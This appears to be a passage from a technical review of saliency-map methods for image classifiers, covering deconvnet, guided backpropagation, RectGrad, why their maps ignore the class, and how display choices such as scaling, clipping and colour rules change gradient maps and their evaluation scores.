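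Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, arrived at the same rule, which they called DeSaliNet. They compared the eight backward passes that result from including or omitting the switches, the forward ReLU pattern and the backward rectification. Only the versions with backward rectification recovered the edges of the photograph. The forward ReLU pattern made the images considerably sharper, and the switches helped only slightly.

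Sharper maps did not locate objects better. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from AlexNet, an early deep classifier, to start a standard segmentation algorithm on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with marked objects. The average overlap with the marked object was 57.1% for the true gradient, 55.6% for guided backpropagation and 48.3% for deconvnet. A fixed blob, the same for every photograph, reached 46.3%. The researchers suggest that the segmentation algorithm works better with diffuse maps, since a map of outlines can leave holes in the object. That may have lowered guided backpropagation's score by a few points, but deconvnet's score was only two points above the blob's.

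### The worked network again

In the small network from the first section, at the input (2, 1), the signals arriving at h1, h2 and h3 are 1, −2 and 1 for class A, and 3, −1 and 3 for class B. Only h3 is inactive.

| Signal passed on | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: h1, h2, h3 | 1, −2, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B: h1, h2, h3 | 3, −1, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 |

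The weights on the two features are (1, 1) for h1, (1, −1) for h2 and (−1, 0) for h3. For A, deconvnet therefore gives (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1), and guided backpropagation gives (1, 1).

| Map | True gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Class B | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |

Software usually scales a map before displaying it. If the largest value is scaled to 1, both classes get the same map, (0, 1) with deconvnet and (1, 1) with guided backpropagation. The true gradients still differ, at about (−0.33, 1) and (0.5, 1). The modified maps coincide because both classes have positive weights on h1 and h3 in the same proportion, and the rules discard the signal to h2, where the classes differ. A toy network can't show how common this is, but *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*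 (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) reports nearly the same effect in a full-sized classifier.

Deconvnet's map doesn't depend on the input here either. Without pooling, only the weights affect its backward pass, so it returns (0, 1) for class A at every input.

### Why these maps are not gradients

As the first section showed, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 lowers A's logit by 0.1. Treating the guided map as a gradient would imply a rise of 0.1 instead, and treating the deconvnet map as one would imply no change. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that the two methods compute an "imputed version" of the gradient.

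In a network with one hidden layer, the guided map is the gradient of a different network, from which someone has deleted all the negative output weights. Here the logits of that network are

A⁺ = h1 + h3
B⁺ = 3h1 + 3h3

B⁺ is always three times A⁺, which explains the identical maps. Deconvnet also ignores the ReLUs, so its map for A is the gradient of (x1 + x2) + (−x1) = x2. In a deeper network, the weights to delete are not fixed, because the sign of a backward signal depends on which units are active in later layers.

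Negative signals carry information about evidence against a class, and discarding them can also hide evidence for the class. The derivative of A with respect to x2 is 3. Of this, 1 comes through h1 and 2 comes through h2, because raising x2 lowers h2, which in turn raises A. Guided backpropagation discards the signal to h2, so it omits most of the effect of x2.

The same loss changes the sum of the gradient-times-input products. For A, these products add up to its logit of 1. With the guided map in place of the gradient, they add up to 3, which is h1's contribution before h2 subtracts 2.

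Reversing the sign of the explained output can even erase the guided backpropagation map. Suppose a user wants to know why the network scores B above A and explains the logit difference B − A = 2h1 + h2 + 2h3. All the backward signals are positive, so guided backpropagation gives the true gradient, (3, 1). For A − B, the true gradient only changes sign, but guided backpropagation sets every backward signal to zero because they are all negative, which leaves the map blank.

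Subtracting the guided map for A from the one for B gives (2, 2), which is the wrong answer. The general reason is that rectifying the signal makes the backward pass nonlinear, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie*. With true gradients, subtracting two maps always gives the map of the difference.

A guided map can still contain negative values because no ReLU sits between the first layer's weights and the pixels. If h2 were the only active unit with a positive signal, the map would be proportional to (1, −1). These values reflect how pixels affect the units that passed a signal, so a value's sign may not match the pixel's effect on the class score.

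### RectGrad

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a stricter rule, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad. With a for a unit's output, it passes on

R if a × R > τ, otherwise 0

The threshold τ is a chosen percentile of the products a × R in each layer. At the input layer, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative products to zero.

With τ = 0, RectGrad gives guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative products removed. Adding a tiny positive number to the activation a also lets positive signals through inactive units, which gives the corresponding version of deconvnet. RectGrad therefore generalizes both ReLU rules, though the final maps match only after the extra steps at the pixels.

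Kim and colleagues justify the product with the function a1 + 10a2 − 100a3 + 1000a4 at (3, 2, 1, 0). The four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0, so the product correctly identifies a2 as the largest positive contributor. The largest value alone would point to a1, and the largest derivative alone to a4. The product also discards a3, which affects the output most. Kim and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, but strong evidence against a class can matter just as much to that choice.

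On ImageNet photographs, RectGrad maps hardly changed as the threshold rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The group attributes this to most ReLU outputs being zero, which keeps the threshold near zero and makes the maps resemble guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Above the 95th percentile, only a few details remained, such as the spots on a butterfly's wings. Most comparisons with other methods used the 98th percentile.

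A higher threshold doesn't separate the classes in the worked network. The products at h1, h2 and h3 are 3, −2 and 0 for A, and 9, −1 and 0 for B. Only h1 can pass a non-negative threshold, so the maps are (2, 1) for A and (6, 3) for B, which look the same after scaling. Kim and colleagues reported that RectGrad responds to the class in real networks, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on the later layers. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) classify both RectGrad and guided backpropagation as "negative filtering" rules in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

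### Do irrelevant features cause the noise?

RectGrad is based on Kim and colleagues' argument that saliency maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. In their account, background features activate ReLUs, the active ReLUs let gradients through, and repeated multiplication makes small background gradients larger on the way to the pixels.

The group covered part of the internal activity of a CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 photographs. Covering activity on the object reduced the correct class's lead more than covering activity in the background. Yet the layers seemed to keep both kinds of feature about equally often, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not measure it. This supports their view that irrelevant activity gets through, but it doesn't show that such activity causes most of the grain. Strides and pooling produce grain even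 in an untrained network, as explained earlier.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels and trained a classifier on these images. The gradient maps still had non-zero values in the patch, which they took as proof that the maps can be "untruthful". For the numerical comparison, they used the same patch in every image, and RectGrad and DeepLIFT gave the patch the lowest scores.

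A patch that is the same in every image can't help tell classes apart, but such images don't train the network to ignore changes in the patch either. A convolutional network also applies the same weights there as everywhere else. Changing the patch could well change the output, so a non-zero gradient there doesn't show that the map misrepresents the model.

### Networks without ReLUs

The three rules rely on units being either fully on or off. Many transformers use GELU instead of ReLU, and some networks use a similar function called Swish or SiLU. *DAVE* (2026) writes both as the input t multiplied by a smooth gate between 0 and 1. For GELU, the gate is Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

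The slope of a ReLU equals its gate, which is 0 or 1. GELU's slope has an extra term because the gate also changes with t:

slope = Φ(t) + t φ(t)

Here φ is the standard normal density. At t = −1 the gate is 0.16 but the slope is −0.08, so ordinary backpropagation through this unit shrinks the signal and reverses its sign.

Guided backpropagation has no single definition for activations other than ReLU. With a ReLU, it doesn't matter whether a program removes negative signals before or after multiplying by the slope. With GELU at t = −1, where the slope is about −0.08, an arriving signal of 1 becomes −0.08 if the program rectifies first and 0 if it multiplies first. For a signal of −1, the results are 0 and 0.08. Deconvnet's rule is easy to apply to any unit, but its original justification fails for GELU, whose output can be negative. If a program modifies only ReLUs and the network has none,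 it will return the ordinary gradient, even if it labels the map "guided backpropagation".

Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by multiplying the signal by the gate and ignoring the gate's slope. At t = −1, a signal of 1 becomes 0.16 and a signal of −1 becomes −0.16. This keeps the negative signals that deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad discard, though the result is still not the model's gradient.

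## Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation images ignore the class

In the small worked network, deconvnet gave classes A and B the same map after scaling, and so did guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found nearly the same result in VGG-16, which has 1,000 classes. They computed maps of a tabby cat photograph for the highest logit and for several logits picked at random. The vanilla gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation produced much the same image of the cat each time, which makes them class-insensitive.

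The group then picked two random logits for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two logits' maps. The average distance was much larger for vanilla gradients than for deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in the trained VGG-16 and in an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained network's logits don't correspond to real classes, so its gradient maps differ between logits only in their noise. The test therefore counts against deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but it is not evidence that vanilla gradients explain the class.

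Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported the problem two years earlier. They ran AlexNet forward on a photograph and stored which ReLUs were active and which positions the max-pooling layers had selected. They then ran backward passes from the most active unit in a layer, a random unit, or a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting images barely differed, especially when the passes started from the deepest layers. The stored information evidently shaped the image far more than the choice of unit.

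Mahendran and Vedaldi saw this with the true gradient too, although Nie and colleagues cite them as finding gradient maps sensitive to the class. The disagreement may come from how each group compared maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye. Two fuzzy maps can cover the same part of a photograph while differing in their pixel values, and a pixel-by-pixel distance would detect that difference.

Their result also affects how to interpret Zeiler and Fergus's projections. Each projection started from a photograph that strongly excited the unit, and these photographs already showed much about the unit before any backward pass. For deep units, the projection may add little beyond the outlines in the photograph.

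Mahendran and Vedaldi trained other networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output to find out how much of a photograph the stored information contains. The reconstruction error with both the pooling positions and the ReLU pattern was 15% lower than with the pooling positions alone, and 46% lower than with the ReLU pattern alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records where the waves in an image lie but not how strong they are. An image rebuilt from the correct phases and random strengths still shows the edges.

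### How an untrained network returns the photograph

Nie and colleagues explain the effect with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. (They call it a three-layer network because they count the input.) Let y_j be the patch of the image at position j, written as a vector, and w_i the weights of convolutional filter i. The logit of class k is

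f_k = Σ_i Σ_j V_ijk × ReLU(w_i · y_j)

The top weights V and the filter weights w are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero and standard deviation c. For guided backpropagation, the argument has five steps.

1. The signal that arrives at filter i and position j is the top weight V_ijk. It passes only if it is positive and the filter responds to the patch, which means that w_i · y_j is positive.
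2. Each signal that passes adds a positive multiple of w_i to the map at position j. With many filters, the average of these additions is close to its expected value. The top weights are independent of the filters, so this expected value is the product of two separate averages.
3. The first is the average top weight after rectification, c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. It is the same for every class.
4. The second is the average filter, with a zero for every filter that does not respond. The filters that respond all point to the patch's side. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, because they are as often positive as negative, but their components along the patch are all positive. The average is therefore c/√(2π) × y_j/|y_j|, which points along the patch.
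5. Adding these vectors at their positions in the image approximately rebuilds the image.

The class enters only through the top weights, and the average in step 3 removes it.

Eight filters are enough to see this happen. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (2, 1), and the filters have length 1 and point in eight evenly spaced directions, starting from (1, 0). Four of them respond to the patch: (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Give two classes opposite top weights on these four:

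| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Top weights | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| True gradient | (0.41, −1) | (−0.41, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |

The true gradients for the two classes point in opposite directions, but the guided maps lie on either side of the patch, 27 and 18 degrees from it. With more filters and random top weights, both maps would move closer to the patch.

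The true gradient keeps the negative top weights, so the average in step 3 is zero instead of 0.4c. Only the random remainder is left, and Nie and colleagues prove that the map is approximately Gaussian noise. Deconvnet keeps only positive top weights, but it fails at step 4 because it includes filters that didn't respond to the patch, and the average over all filters is zero. Without pooling, its map is also noise.

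Deconvnet's backward pass ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass, but max-pooling mostly makes up for this. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so the largest value in a pooling group almost always comes from a filter that responded to its patch. Deconvnet sends the signal only to the position of that largest value, so its map resembles guided backpropagation's. The match is imperfect because every value in a group may be zero and pooling ignores positive responses that are not the largest. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the odd textures in deconvnet images.

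### Why small filters help

Step 2 needs enough filters for the averages to converge. The number needed grows roughly as p/e², where p is the number of weights in a filter and e is the permitted error. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. For an error of 0.1, Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of 1,000 filters. The formula gives 2,700, but it leaves out constant factors. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has a weight for each of the photograph's 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

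The experiments support this. In an untrained network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat, while deconvnet and the true gradient produced noise. Adding a max-pooling layer made the deconvnet image recognisable too. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even when the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden units and the photograph was reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a worse image than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

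The formula would require 14,700 filters of 7 by 7 pixels rather than 256, but that number is an upper bound, and people can recognise a cat in an image with a lot of noise.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes a network with no biases and many filters, whose weights are random, independent and zero-mean. It also treats all patches as vectors of equal length and ignores the image's borders. If the lengths differ, step 4 still gives every patch the same strength, which brightens the dark areas of the rebuilt image relative to the bright ones. Nie and colleagues argue that in deeper untrained networks with wide layers, the signals reaching the first layer again behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the five steps still apply. In an untrained VGG-16, both guided backpropagation and deconvnet reproduced the photograph's fine detail.

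Zheng and colleagues show that the weights need not be Gaussian, as long as a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. Their proof also covers other rules that discard negative signals, such as RectGrad. In an untrained VGG-16, filters drawn from a ring reproduced the photograph about as well as Gaussian ones. Filters with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse and distorted the colours. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to some directions being more likely than others, but the explanation seems incomplete. A filter's response is the sum of at least 27 terms, and such sums are close to Gaussian even if the individual weights are not, so the theory gives little reason to expect a large difference.

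### From full to partial recovery

The main assumption does not hold after training, because trained filters do not point equally in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore claim only that a trained network's map partially recovers the photograph, showing the parts that still have an active path to the logits.

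Their explanation for why these parts don't depend on the class is less rigorous than the theorem. They argue that every unit in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has nearly the same guided map, F(x). A class's map is a sum of these maps with positive weights, so it is also proportional to F(x). They support this by showing that the weights leading into two of these units have very similar histograms. But two units can have the same histogram and quite different weights, because a histogram doesn't record which input each weight belongs to. The direct comparisons of maps are better evidence than this step.

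An experiment with partly trained networks is more persuasive. It used versions of VGG-16 with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, adding trained weights to the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the map, even though a network with random final layers can't classify anything. In a second version with only one random layer, the map was blurry if that layer was the first convolutional one, but stayed clean and free of background if it was a late one.

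Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough for VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided maps stayed almost the same. A guided map therefore can't show why the network classifies one picture as a panda and the other as a busby. The change in the vanilla map is weaker evidence that it depends on the class than they suggest, because gradients can differ greatly between nearly identical images even when the predicted class stays the same.

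Guided backpropagation maps of trained networks looked much like the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, but they left out some background edges that the detector kept. The trained convolutional layers determine which edges survive, and the network's decision also depends on those layers, so Nie and colleagues go too far when they write that deconvnet and guided backpropagation are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The maps lack the final step, in which the network weighs the surviving evidence for one class against another.

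Negative weights seem important in that step. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) projected the channels of a classifier's last convolutional stage back to the pixels and combined the projections using the weights of the predicted class. In photographs of birds and pets, the positively weighted channels and the negatively weighted channels each gave an image of both the animal and its background. When Shu added the two images, much of the background cancelled and the animal stood out. Shu's projections include a trained rescaling step, so they are not guided backpropagation maps, but they support the idea that discarding negative signals prevents a cancellation that would remove content common to many channels.

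### What the rank-1 theorem covers

Sixt and colleagues offer a second explanation of class insensitivity, but their theorem applies to a different group of methods, those that use the z⁺ rule. These include deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rule divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions only, so each layer of the backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

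The theorem states that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector. For example, take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the signals for two classes be the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
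| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After enough layers, the class affects only the map's overall magnitude, and scaling the map for display removes this difference. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. It also describes an infinite product, but in simulations with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, seven multiplications were enough to make all columns point the same way to within rounding error. Convolutions converge more slowly across the whole image because each one mixes only neighbouring positions.

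The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, deconvnet or RectGrad, because they rectify the signal but multiply it by the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues cite the theory of Nie's group and add their own measurements. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. These three methods scored close to 1, as did the methods that use the z⁺ rule. Methods that follow the true gradient scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

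In another test, the group started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and measured how similar the signals became as they propagated back to the pixels. For the class-insensitive methods, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99. These methods included PatternNet and PatternAttribution, so replacing weights with patterns doesn't solve the problem either. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other.

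A rank-1 product and the recovery argument can both explain why the maps ignore the class, but only the recovery argument also explains why they resemble the photograph. To test the two theories against each other, Zheng and colleagues either randomised the top layers of VGG-16 or set most of the weights there to zero. Random weights barely changed the maps, but removing weights damaged them badly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that random weights still average out as in step 4, while a handful of remaining weights cannot. This result fits the recovery argument well, but it is weaker evidence against the rank-1 theorem. Sixt and colleagues had already noted that convergence in convolutional layers can be local, which would allow sparse top layers to change where a map is bright.

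In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. Vanilla gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly did. Sixt and colleagues later found a programming error that had exaggerated this result for the early layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object that the test rewards noisy maps, and that strongly active units in the lower layers tend to dominate the output even when the layers above them are random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a version of the test with specially designed tasks.

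### What the images can still show

Zheng and colleagues accept that these methods largely recover the input, but they think the maps are useful for showing which information from the photograph the network used. They consider it a mistake to read the maps as scores for each pixel. For a photograph of a bird, the guided map of an untrained VGG-16 includes the leaves and branches in the background. In the trained network's map, the leaves and branches are gone and the bird's outline remains. When they started the backward pass from the activity in a middle layer instead of from a class, the branches reappeared but the colours did not. They infer that the lower layers discard colour and the higher ones discard the background.

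Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise found that guided backpropagation highlights whatever foreground object the network has detected, regardless of the class being explained. In their segmentation test, described in the previous section, the network had learned only 215 of the 445 object categories, so the maps could outline unfamiliar objects too. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches and recorded how fast the class score fell, and guided backpropagation did better than vanilla gradients. This result is compatible with class insensitivity because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain one main object. Blurring that object will lower the score of the correct class even if the map would have been the same for any other class.

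Zheng and colleagues also fed guided maps back into the network. For each CIFAR-10 image, they measured how closely the last-layer activity produced by the map, weighted by its importance for the decision, matched the activity produced by the original image. The results formed two clusters, one in which the map alone reproduced most of the evidence for the decision and one in which it didn't. The network classified images in the first cluster more accurately. A high score doesn't show that a map is a good explanation, because an exact copy of the image would score perfectly. But the difference between the clusters suggests that the network makes more mistakes when it depends on information that the map leaves out, such as colour.

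The defence holds for questions about the convolutional layers, such as whether a network still responds to the background at a certain depth, but not for questions about a particular class. If an edge feeds an active unit that counts against the class, the map shows it as clearly as an edge that supports the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" may therefore outline both animals.

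A user can check for both problems by computing two more maps. The first is for an unrelated class. If it looks the same as the original, nothing in the original explains why the network preferred one class to the other. The second is for the original class, but from an untrained copy of the network. Outlines that appear in both this map and the original could come from the architecture and the photograph alone, so what the network has learned shows mainly in the parts of the photograph that the original map leaves out.

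## Display choices that shape a gradient map

For a colour photograph, the input gradient has three signed derivatives per pixel, but a map shows only one colour per pixel. Whoever makes the map chooses how to turn the derivatives into a colour, and this choice can change which pixel looks most important. For a four-pixel patch of a larger photograph, the table gives the derivatives of a class's logit with respect to red, green and blue, followed by five ways to combine them.

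| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Signed sum | Absolute value of the sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6, −7, 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 10.5 |
| Top right | 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Bottom left | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Bottom right | −5, −5, −4 | −14 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 8.1 |

Every pixel ranks first under at least one rule because each rule measures the effect of a different small change to the pixel. The signed sum gives the effect of raising all three colours equally, which brightens the pixel. The largest absolute value gives the strongest effect of changing one colour by one unit. The sum of absolute values gives the strongest effect when each colour can change by up to one unit, and the norm gives the strongest effect of a colour change of total length one.

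With a signed sum, a pixel whose derivatives cancel looks the same as one whose derivatives are all zero. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining networks that process video, addresses the same problem when it adds up scores from different blocks of a network. It divides the absolute value of the signed sum by the sum of the absolute values, and lowers the score where this ratio is small. For the colour derivatives in the patch, the ratio is 4/18, or 0.22, at the top left pixel and 1 at the others. But lowering the top left pixel's score would hide the fact that shifting its colour from green towards red would raise the logit considerably.

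### Signed or absolute values

Smilkov and colleagues recommend choosing between signed and absolute gradient values according to the dataset. The sign is useful on MNIST, where digits are always white on black, because a positive derivative means that brightening that pixel would raise the class score. On ImageNet, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this may be because the sign depends on whether the object is lighter or darker than its surroundings. A network should recognise both a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one, but brightening the ball would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second.

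Absolute values hide the direction of the effect. The two bottom pixels look similar after the conversion, at 11 and 14, although brightening one raises the logit and brightening the other lowers it.

With SmoothGrad, taking absolute values before averaging rather than after can reverse the ranking of two derivatives. Suppose one derivative is 9 for the first noisy copy of a photograph and −7 for the second, while another derivative is 3 for both. Averaging first gives 1 and 3, but taking absolute values first gives 8 and 3.

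### From numbers to a picture

Suppose the user sums the absolute values. A stray pixel elsewhere in the photograph has a value of 180, but 99% of the pixels have values of 15 or less. The next table shows the patch at each of the remaining steps.

| Step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 18 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Divided by the photograph's maximum, without clipping | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
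| Clipped at 15 and divided by 15 instead | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Then blurred | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Then mixed equally with the photograph | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, which can make an unclipped map almost entirely black. They found that capping values at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this. However, capping makes the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, equally bright, which hides the differences among them.

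The blur in this example gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours' values within the patch. The bottom left pixel then ranks highest because both of its neighbours have high values. Blurring before clipping would have kept the top left pixel highest, at 14 against 13.5. A blur can hide the grain that pooling and strides cause, but unlike SmoothGrad, it mixes the scores of different pixels.

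The photograph used for the overlay has brightness 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 at the four pixels. The top right pixel, which had the lowest score at every earlier step, is the brightest in the final picture. An overlay helps viewers see where a score lies, but it also adds the photograph's outlines to the map, much as multiplying by the input does. Showing the map beside the photograph avoids this.

Scaling each map separately also hides differences between images. If one photograph's gradients were all a tenth as large as another's, its map would look just as bright. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides every map in a set by the 99th percentile of the whole set. This works best with gradients of logits, because gradients of probabilities would make the maps of confident predictions dark.

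Signed maps need a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero. Min–max scaling, which sends the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, moves zero away from that colour. It turns the patch's signed sums into 0.72, 0.92, 1 and 0, and a derivative of zero would become 0.56. In greyscale, the bottom right pixel would be black, although its sum has the largest absolute value. Dividing by the largest absolute value keeps zero in place. Tětková and colleagues use a red–white–green scale, whose middle is neutral, but many colour-blind people confuse red and green.

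Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map to the range from 0 to 1 before subtracting one from the other, and displayed the difference in colors running from blue through gray to red. This scaling can remove a real difference. In the small network from the first section, the logit gradients differ by (3, 1). Dividing each gradient by its largest entry before subtracting changes the difference to about (0.83, 0), so x2 disappears from the map.

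### Which choices change a score

Researchers usually compute evaluation scores from a map's numerical values, so the choice of colours doesn't affect the scores, but many of the earlier steps do. Some scores depend only on how the pixels rank, such as those computed by deleting pixels from the most to the least salient. Others depend on the values themselves, such as the share of a map's total saliency that falls on the object.

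| Choice | Changes the order of pixels? | Changes the object's share of the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, rule for combining colours, blurring | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping at a high percentile | Only by creating ties at the top | Yes |
| Min–max scaling | No | Yes, unless the minimum is already zero |
| Dividing by a positive number | No | No |
| Colour scale, overlay | No | No |

For example, if the object covers the two left pixels of the patch, its share of the sums of absolute values is 29/52, or 0.56. Min–max scaling within the patch subtracts 9 from every pixel and raises the share to 11/16, or 0.69. Dividing by a positive number can still matter if a score uses a fixed threshold or averages values across images.

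*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* applied min–max scaling to every map before computing its scores. This leaves the deletion scores unchanged, but the benchmark also measures infidelity, which compares the output change predicted from a map with the actual change. If all four pixels in the patch brighten by 0.1, the signed sums predict that the logit will rise by 1, which is correct for a small enough change. The sums of absolute values predict 5.2, and the min–max-scaled signed sums predict 0.26. A poor infidelity score can therefore result from the scaling rather than the gradient.

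### Measured effects on scores

Tětková and colleagues measured how much the rule for combining colours matters. They trained a network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection, in photographs of barley grains. In the removal test, which used 389 images, they replaced up to 20% of the pixels with the image's mean value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much the predicted probability fell. They also tested, on 173 images, how well the maps picked out the areas an annotator had marked as evidence, where a score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Higher scores are better in both tests.

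| Method | Removal, signed mean | Removal, largest absolute value | Marked areas, signed mean | Marked areas, largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.697 | 0.304 | 0.731 | 0.955 |
| Gradient times input | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.756 | 0.973 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.431 | 0.787 | 0.979 |
| Deconvnet | 0.028 | 0.256 | 0.637 | 0.858 |

In the removal test, vanilla gradients did far better than guided backpropagation when the maps used the signed mean, but worse when they used absolute values. One likely reason is that the researchers had masked the background. If the mask was black, the image's mean was darker than the grain, so replacing a grain pixel with that mean darkened it. Darkening a pixel with a positive vanilla gradient lowers the score, but the signs in guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps need not match the pixels' effects. In the comparison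 with marked areas, absolute values did better for all four methods, because a signed map ranks pixels with negative derivatives last even inside the marked area.

The effect was much smaller for a second network, which detected grains with missing husk. Its removal scores for vanilla gradients were 0.519 with the signed mean and 0.538 with the largest absolute value. For guided backpropagation, they were 0.507 and 0.557. Tětková and colleagues recommend first deciding what the map should mean, then choosing a colour rule to match, and only then looking for a method that does well with that rule.

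*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried ten rules for combining colour channels on computer-generated scenes in which the object relevant to a question was known. The squared norm worked best for the share of total saliency on that object, while the largest absolute value worked best for the share of top-ranked pixels on it. Squaring the norm makes the largest values count for more of the total but can't change their order, so it can improve only the first score. The paper reports each method with its best rule, which shows what the method can achieve but not what to expect when the relevant object is unknown.

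In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best results. They compared explanations of a heart-recording classifier with segments that experts had marked in 20 cases. For the standard recordings, absolute values worked best with Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method, but min–max-scaled signed values worked best with LIME and another method that alters the input. When they transferred the attribution scores to a three-dimensional view of the heart's electrical activity, signed values worked best with every method. They chose the settings and thresholds on the same 20 cases they used for the final evaluation, so these settings may not work best for other patients.

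Some uses are less sensitive to such choices. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) scores image generators by reducing each map to a single number. The scores correlated strongly with human error rates whether the researchers used the median, the mean, a norm or several other summaries. With the median, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.96 across four datasets. But summarising a whole map is a different task from ranking its pixels, so this result doesn't make the colour rule less important.

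### Effects on viewers

In *See What I Mean?* (2025), Labarta, Hoang and colleagues tested three colour scales on 455 people recruited online. Each person viewed 16 images and their maps and judged whether a classifier's prediction was correct. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME, and each participant saw all three colour scales. Two, BWR and Coolwarm, run from blue to red through a pale middle. The third, Cividis, runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies.

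Labarta and colleagues report that the colour scale made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. However, their published tests compare people with and without visual impairments under each scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other. Participants were also right only 51.4% of the time, despite an average confidence of 73%. With accuracy so close to chance, the study could hardly have detected a benefit from better colours.

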